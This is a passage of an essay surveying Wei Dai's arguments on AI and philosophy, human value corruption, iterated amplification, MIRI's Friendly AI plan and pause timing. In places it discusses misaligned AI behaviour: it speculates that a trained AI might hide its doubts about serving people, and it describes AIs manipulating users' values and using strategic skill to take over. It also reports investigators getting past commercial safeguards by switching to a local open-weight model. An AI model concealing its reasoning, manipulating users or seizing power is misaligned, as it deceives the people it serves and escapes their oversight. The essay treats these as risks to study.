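Physicists describe a world of particles and fields, and nobody knows exactly which patterns in it count as pain or as you. People get by because they keep their everyday picture of the world and consult physics only when they need it. One commenter said that learning that apples are made of atoms hadn't made it hard for him to eat them. The everyday picture is enough for apples, but it may not be enough for pain or personal identity, since it doesn't tell us whether a simulated brain can suffer or which of two copies is you.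 An AI that planned directly in terms of physics would need answers to such questions before it could look after anyone.

### The broken random number generator

Dai's 2025 post begins with a story from an internship in the cryptography research department of a large software company. Someone in another department had invented a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should be unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know its secret starting value. The standard advice is to use an established algorithm that experts have spent years trying to break, but the inventor wanted to put his own into a product. None of the three staff cryptographers specialised in breaking such programs, so Dai got the job of trying to break this one, though he had no experience either. He quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up.

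Cryptographers have many experiences like this, and they learn not to trust their own confidence. They tell newcomers "don't roll your own crypto". Dai wants people who work on AI to be as wary of their own confidence in philosophy, but this is harder to teach because clean attacks are rare in philosophy. If you show that a theory has an absurd implication, its defender can accept the absurdity. Philosophy also has no established algorithm to use instead. Dai says he has almost always failed to talk people out of their confidence, and that this is one reason he is so pessimistic about AI.

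Some readers objected that people need to invent theories if anyone is to find a good one. Dai had addressed this in a footnote. He doesn't mind people inventing theories, but he doesn't want them to build highly consequential systems that depend on one. He wants designers to explain why their system would turn out well, or at least acceptably, under every metaethical theory that people find plausible. This test is hard to pass because deferring to people will sometimes conflict with following moral truth. A design that passed would probably have to put off choosing between them.

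### Could an aligned AI do the philosophy for us?

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai described five ways for things to go well, but thought something would probably go wrong with each. Humans could solve the important philosophical problems first and program the answers into AI. They could solve metaphilosophy and program that in. They could have AI learn philosophical reasoning from people, or consult simulated people. They could stop technological progress after AI but before colonising space, and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. Or they could build corrigible AIs, which would protect the users who care about philosophy until those users had worked it out.

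Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most optimistic about corrigible AI because its overseers, if they care about getting philosophy right, can ask it for help, including with metaphilosophy. Dai answered that an AI might corrupt its overseers' values while helping, even by accident, and that a cautious overseer might not know which questions were safe to discuss. Shah replied that people already face such risks when they think for themselves, and that the AI could hold back dangerous questions until it had helped its overseers develop a theory of how values get corrupted.

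Dai also said that solving metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, so an AI probably won't help much with it unless humans have made progress first. Shah found this unconvincing. If the problem is too hard for AI, human work beforehand may not change that, and if it isn't, it is unclear why an AI would need humans to start.

Dai then made a better argument, that AI could help philosophy and still leave it further behind technology. The obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning is the risky imitation Dai had criticised, and companies will spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. Shah thought the gap might shrink, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and AI has more room to improve on them, though he added that his intuitions about this were probably wrong. Neither had much evidence in 2019, but Dai needs only the more modest claim that philosophy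 will fall further behind unless someone works to prevent it.

### Is metaphilosophy too broad?

By 2023 Dai was wondering why almost nobody had joined him. He described four unnamed acquaintances. One expected the first advanced AI to turn people into digital minds, who could then answer the philosophical questions. Another had an idea that was pretty sure to work, but was too busy to publish it. A third kept the subject in the back of their mind, and a fourth thought it was important but was better suited to other work.

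A commenter who was building a company told him that the concept is "hopelessly broad", because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem eventually reaches it. The commenter also thought that people reason badly without regular feedback from reality, and that running a company would teach him more philosophy than thinking in isolation. He said that physicists build particle accelerators, so philosophers should expect to do something equally demanding, such as creating institutions. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up this way. The commenter's answer was mostly about his own values and practical decisions. These matter, but it's hard to see how anyone could learn from running a company whether a simulated mind suffers.

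The critic was right that the goal is vague. Dai says he wants to understand philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning, but he can't say how anyone would recognise success. The critic also suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy. Another commenter pointed out that this could make the work more urgent, because if there is no right answer for an AI to discover, people should decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate to something smarter than themselves.

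Dai did try to divide the work into smaller pieces by publishing a list in 2019 of problems in AI alignment that philosophers could help with. Six years later, he could name only one philosopher, Amanda Askell, who was working in alignment or closely with alignment researchers. He wondered whether AI companies were wary of professional philosophers because of bioethics, where expert oversight had not prevented what he saw as bad decisions, such as banning trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers during the COVID pandemic. If so, he thought, the companies should be warning everyone that civilisation isn't ready for AI.

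### Alignment against philosophical competence

Apart from a lasting pause in AI development, Dai's main hope had been for AIs that are both aligned and good at philosophy. He has since argued that the two goals conflict. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about what values are, and an AI with that uncertainty can't be sure it should serve people. If there are objective moral truths, they may require something else. And if an AI's real values are the ones it would hold after long reflection, they may not match ours.

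A developer who trains an AI to be reliably aligned will tend to discourage any reasoning that raises these doubts. Dai thinks the AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, since that belief makes obedience easiest to justify. It might instead profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to itself, or keep its doubts and hide them. Corrigibility has a similar problem, because an AI that is better at philosophy than its users would often have to accept corrections that it has good reason to think are wrong. Dai said he was still unsure how much weight to give the argument, which is a prediction about training, not an experimental result.

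One reply is that one system doesn't have to do everything. One AI could do philosophical research without acting on its conclusions, another could use the research to plan on people's behalf, and others could just follow instructions. If that worked, developers wouldn't have to train the research AI to be loyal, and it could doubt anything. But developers now tend to train these abilities into one general model, and people would still need a way to tell whether the research was good.

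### Mathematics and philosophy in 2026

AI systems proved major open theorems in 2026 but still have had no comparable success in philosophy. Dai had expected AI to do best where people can check the answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates the models' philosophical answers as better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of PhD students. That is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, the gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and philosophy is already very wide.

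The gap may not last. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that people know some philosophy even though evolution didn't select them for it, so AIs deliberately trained for it should be able to do better. He also thinks that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers could therefore grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning until the AIs surpassed them, and those AIs could then grade the next generation. In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. A small bias in the original graders' taste could pass unnoticed from one generation to the next.

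The essay also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity, for example. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask those AIs about philosophy. The plan at least begins with evidence. But as Bentham's Bulldog admits, the best way to predict an election may not be the best way to decide what matters.

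Some of Dai's critics see nothing special about philosophy, since an AI could also propose an economic policy that looks good but is bad. But a bad economic policy usually does visible damage sooner or later, while a mistake about which beings matter might never become obvious. Dai also worries that AI could seem to get better at philosophy without improving enough. Almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy when he wrote about this, but many more people would trust it then, and it could be hard to talk them out of it.

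### Strategic competence

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Dai suggested a target that may be easier, making AIs better at high-level strategy, or judging where large decisions are likely to lead. A strategically competent AI might see that it is too dangerous for AIs to keep building more capable AIs while they are still poor at alignment and philosophy. It could then help persuade people to pause.

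Feedback on grand strategy is sparse too, and people have to judge much of it themselves. But Dai thinks they have a clearer idea of what good strategy is than of what good philosophy is, and an AI can begin with smaller strategic problems that are easier to train on. He would rather have AIs advise people than refuse to work, because companies could easily train refusals away. He warned that the plan would backfire if the AIs were not aligned, because being better at strategy would help them take over.

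One commenter thought that a model with good general reasoning might recommend slowing down if someone asked it. But a second pointed out that plenty of people already understand the danger and can't coordinate the rest of the world. A third worried that companies would train their AIs to underestimate the risks of more capable systems, in which case people might get poor strategic advice even from an AI that could give better.

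## What dangers remain if AI does what people want, and what should be done?

An aligned AI can still be dangerous if the people it serves want the wrong things. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai argued that such an AI might corrupt its users' values by accident, and that other people's AIs might do so on purpose. He calls these human safety problems, meaning the ways human values and judgement fail when people face new situations, hold great power or are manipulated.

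### When human values fail

Dai compares human values to machine learning systems. A program that recognises ordinary photographs well may fail on a kind of picture absent from its training data, or when somebody alters a few pixels to fool it. Dai sees no reason to think human values are more robust. Issa Rice's wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI", full of security holes and tested only on a very narrow range of inputs.

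Suppose your computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Would it be wrong to switch it off? Does it matter whether you save the game first, whether you plan to resume it, or whether an identical copy is running somewhere else? Leaving it on forever could also be wrong, because it might waste resources that could do more good.

Dai put these questions to a commenter in 2018, after the commenter said that instinct was safer than reflection. The commenter argued that someone whose grand theory requires killing a whole class of people should listen to the gut feeling that this is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience, but then decided that instinct and reflection should check each other. Having each check the other helps more with massacres than with the game, because most people have neither a firm instinct nor a good theory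 about the game.

An AI could cause such failures while sincerely trying to help. It might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, invent something far more addictive than today's social media, or produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Even trying to find out what you would like most is risky, because a search through enough options may turn up one that exploits a flaw in your judgement.

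Dai expects deliberate manipulation to be easier than defence. Somebody who trains an AI to change your values can check whether you have accepted the new ones or now act in ways that benefit the manipulator. An AI that protects you must tell manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to train it to do that. You could cut off all contact, even with other people, since an AI might be manipulating you through them, but then you would stop learning from anyone. The manipulator's advantage is clearest for behaviour that shows quickly, such as a purchase or a vote, because a lasting change of values takes longer to measure.

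People's values may be unreliable even if no AI interferes. In "Morality is Scary" (2021), Dai drew on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* to argue that moral beliefs often come from contests for status. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he wrote that these contests amplify random aspects of human values, "with frightening results". If a group admires members who denounce wrongdoing, for example, each member has a reason to denounce a little more than the others, and they may end up condemning things that nobody minded at the start. An AI that gave them what they wanted would help them enforce the new norms. Dai suspects that this may be impossible to fix, because people lose status by admitting that they hold a moral view for the sake of status.

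Dai's argument requires only that status is a poor guide to what is right. Beliefs that people adopt for status can still be true, and campaigners against slavery presumably wanted respect too.

### Objections to iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is a method for building a capable AI from many small steps of human-like judgement. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to AI assistants and combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to answer as the team would, but faster, and use it as the assistant in the next round.

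Dai worries that human judgement may be unsafe. Rohin Shah hoped developers could deal with this by training the people who supervise the AI.

Christiano replied to Shah that people have two separate roles in the method. Some supply the judgement the AI learns from, and developers have to train them well and arrange their work so that their remaining weaknesses do little harm. Others are users, and replacing them with expert supervisors makes no sense because the AI is supposed to help users get what they want. To protect users' values, he suggested studying what corrupts values, building AIs that are especially good at helping people work out what they want, and choosing better default settings for manipulative products. He also thought giving wise people more influence might help.

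This confused Dai, because Christiano had earlier argued that a roughly corrigible AI would help its overseer correct its remaining faults, so that errors would shrink over time. That argument seemed to involve only one person, who trains the AI, corrects it and supplies its goals. Christiano explained that the overseer might be an engineer at Google, who would train the AI to work out how to be corrigible to a user visiting Google's website. Dai then asked whether "corrigible" was still the right word, since Google would hardly let the visitor modify its AI or shut it down. Christiano himself had become less sure that the concept described what happens inside the amplification process. Separating the two roles makes the method clearer, but other research is still needed to address the weaknesses of users.

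Amplification may also speed up the wrong kind of progress, because it suits questions that people can split into parts and check, and philosophical questions may not be like that. Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which somebody creates an aligned AI that is brilliant at designing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had nuclear weapons, but if several countries have the AI, each can ask for them and get them.

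Dai suggested an AI that ultimately answers to a group of simulated people, who reflect in a safe and familiar environment. Shah objected that people learn from hard experience. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was acceptable until he underwent it. Dai answered that the simulated people could choose such experiences when they were ready, and Shah withdrew the objection. But nobody has the computing power to run such a simulation, so the AI would have to begin by learning from ordinary people.

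### Cheap coordination and very large organisations

AIs may be able to cooperate much more cheaply than people can. If one AI has utility function U and another has V, they could build a successor that maximises

w × U + (1 − w) × V,

where the weight w reflects their bargaining power. Suppose each controls half of some territory and a war would destroy most of it. Both would do better by merging. If they can inspect the successor's code before handing everything over, neither has to trust the other afterwards.

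Companies could get a similar benefit without merging goals. Employees have their own aims, so managers must monitor them and settle their disputes, which gets harder as a company grows. A company staffed by copies of one AI would avoid most of this work. Dai therefore expects the most efficient economy to consist of copies of a single AI, or of AIs that share its values, without the variety of values we see today.

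A commenter thought the future economy might be too complicated for central planning. Dai agreed that many separate agents would process information, but he expected them to share values because conflicting incentives waste resources. He also allowed for surprises nobody can foresee. Governments can block efficient mergers, as they do now, but Dai suggested in a 2019 post that a country putting its whole economy under one AI could outcompete those that refused. The people who controlled that AI would have enormous power even if it obeyed them perfectly.

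### The plan to build a Friendly AI first

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became MIRI in 2013, hoped to build a "Friendly" AI, one that would reliably be good for humanity, before anyone built a dangerous one. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes a video from 2011 or earlier in which Eliezer Yudkowsky said that someone had to build Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us."

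Yudkowsky's proposed goal for such an AI was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Dai described a loophole in this goal in "Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit" (2010). A villain learns that the AI will start in a week, so he scans his brain and stores a trillion slightly different copies in a compressed file. If the AI counts each copy as a person, everyone else together gets less than 1% of the influence. The designers would have to decide who counts as a person before they switched the AI on.

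Dai had opposed the plan since 2004, when he wrote on the SL4 mailing list that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of AI and exploring ways to make humans more intelligent. He argued against it again on LessWrong between 2011 and 2013. MIRI eventually gave up the plan, mainly because alignment turned out to be so hard. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (December 2025), Dai argued that it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had been easy.

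He gave five reasons. MIRI was relying on its own controversial metaethics. A small team could not be confident it had found every hidden problem, so it would either never launch its AI or launch it recklessly. Success would have given a few people the power to alter or destroy the world, and most of the world would not have agreed to this. The plan also inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, which made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

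Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the plan in the comments, partly as devil's advocate. He distinguished trying to build Friendly AI from telling people how important AI would be. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg heard about advanced AI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky could have given the talk and made the introduction without planning to build an AI himself. Dai too had wanted more publicity in 2004.

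Byrnes thought the other four objections would apply to whoever built the first superintelligence. A large international project would also depend on doubtful philosophy, miss hidden problems and put a few people in a position to seize power. Much of the world would still object to it. A plan with these faults can be terrible and still be the best one available. His point about publicity seems right, but the rest of his argument depends on whether anyone could delay AI for long, which Byrnes doubts.

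Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed Dai's statement that MIRI planned to "take over the world". In his decade of contact with MIRI, he had mostly seen it do technical research, build a research field and try to make decision-makers more sensible. Dai changed the phrase after this discussion. Habryka also recalled Carl Shulman's prediction that a careful team would abandon any design it could not show to be safe, and thought MIRI had done roughly that. But MIRI stopped because its research failed, so nobody knows what it would have done with a design that seemed to work.

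Another commenter would have wanted a team to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it repeatedly, and had found a fair way to govern its use. Dai replied that even cryptographers have published proofs that widely used systems were secure, and that years later someone found that a proof rested on a false assumption. Those proofs were open to the whole research community, so Dai thought a small, secretive team in a hurry would be much more likely to miss something. In a comment under *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, Dai added that the team might have included only one philosopher.

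### Slower AI and cleverer people

Dai's alternative in 2011 was to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and to delay serious AI work until they grew up. He credits Vernor Vinge and Shulman with earlier versions of the idea. In "Modest Superintelligences" (2012), he imagined starting with a hundred thousand clones as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. His first choice is still a pause combined with human intelligence enhancement.

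Byrnes answered that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more of them would probably bring the same outcome sooner. Selecting embryos for good judgement as well might help, but nobody yet knows how to do it, and parents might not choose it. Byrnes's objection is much weaker if governments hold AI back while the children grow up, but that pause would have to last about twenty years before the children could contribute much.

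Dai has other reasons to want a long pause. His 2019 list "The Main Sources of AI Risk?" contains many separate ways for things to go wrong, and a good outcome may require avoiding all of them. As he notes in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, short pauses may then be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones. To illustrate the effect, he compared the function

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

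with its fourth power. If f is the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years, its fourth power is the chance of solving four such problems, provided they are independent.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade helps half as much as the first if there is one problem to solve, but slightly more than the first if there are four. The percentages are only illustrative, and the effect would be weaker if solving one problem made the others easier.

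People would have to accept the wait. In "AI Safety 'Success Stories'" (2019), Dai described a world that limits AI development while using safer, less capable systems to cure diseases and improve people's lives.

### Legible and illegible problems

For years Dai had wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, so he was puzzled to feel bad when he heard that philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on it. His explanation became *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Company leaders and policymakers can readily recognise and understand legible problems, and will probably not allow an AI's release while these remain unsolved. But they may well allow it while illegible problems remain. Solving a legible problem can therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

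Suppose an AI has a visible fault that will take three years to fix and a hidden fault that will take five, and the company will release the AI once the visible fault is fixed. If the visible fault is fixed in two years instead, the release comes a year earlier, and researchers have one year less to work on the hidden fault before then. By this argument, making a hidden problem visible is almost as valuable as solving it.

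Dai's examples of legible problems include AIs that help terrorists build biological weapons. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, since most readers would not recognise them as real, but he later listed the ones he had tried to explain over the years, including most of the dangers described above. He also suggested that it might be more useful to convince leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist.

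In Dai's restatement, Christiano replies that researchers may have to solve legible problems before they can tackle less legible ones. Aligning current models could teach researchers how to supervise systems more capable than people. This argument was one defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dai would ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

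The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought RLHF did more direct harm by making hidden problems worse. He was suspicious of Dai's argument because it treats good work as harmful on the grounds that other people will respond badly to it. Dai answered that research on making AI more capable is also harmful only if someone deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought that research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. This is true of training a powerful model, but less true of a theoretical advance, which Dai gave as his next example.

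Another commenter argued that researchers do their best work once a problem is visible, because they can test solutions on real systems. The commenter also doubted that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was poor. If so, Carlsmith could improve that document without speeding anything up. This is a good objection, and Dai's argument holds only in a narrower form. He told a different critic that the argument could apply only to the problems that actually delay deployment.

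Several readers doubted that visible problems do much to delay AI deployment. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

Events in 2026 support the doubters in part. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a blog post by henryaj, reports that the leaders of nearly every frontier laboratory were calling for an international agreement to slow or pause development, even as the race continued. These leaders saw the danger, but none would stop alone. Companies did act on some visible risks, though. The post also quotes security investigators who could not analyse a cyberattack with commercial models because the providers' safeguards blocked the malicious code they submitted. They instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

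Such safeguards let a company keep selling a capable model while reducing one well-known danger, much as Dai's argument implies. His assumption about leaders seems to hold better when they can fix a problem without stopping.

### Pause now or later?

In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to Forethought's "Better Futures" essays. *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced the essays, which ask how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. William MacAskill, one of their authors, had estimated that humanity, if it survives, will achieve only 5–10% of its potential value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Dai asked why, given this estimate, MacAskill wanted to wait for human-level AI before pausing development.

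Dai thought an immediate pause in AI development would give people time to work on metaphilosophy, persuade companies to consider AIs that care about doing good but are uncertain what good is, and find ways to make such AIs safer for humans. If development continues, people may lose these opportunities permanently.

Tom Davidson replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help solve these problems, so he would rather have an international pause in two years than one now. He thought willingness to pause was limited and that people should use it at the best moment. An early pause that produced nothing useful might make a later one less likely, and he believed a pause just after GPT-4 would have produced almost nothing useful.

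Dai asked why there could be only one pause. The first pause could set a precedent, create the institutions needed for another, and lead to AIs that were more helpful during the next. He accepted that the timing was less clear if the world could manage only one short pause. But he feared that by the time Davidson wanted to stop, AI would have accelerated technology and manipulation much more than philosophy or strategy. AI might even set philosophy back by convincing people of bad ideas, as some chatbots already do when they flatter their users.

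Davidson expected AI to help philosophy more than the natural sciences, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Dai had noticed the same possibility in another exchange. But the advantage is real only if AI reasons well about philosophy, and Davidson thought current systems had been fairly good at it so far. He also suggested slowing down might be better than stopping, since researchers could then deal with alignment problems as they appeared.

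Their disagreement matters less for what to do now. Davidson supports efforts to bring a pause closer, because the world is very far from one and may need one within two years.
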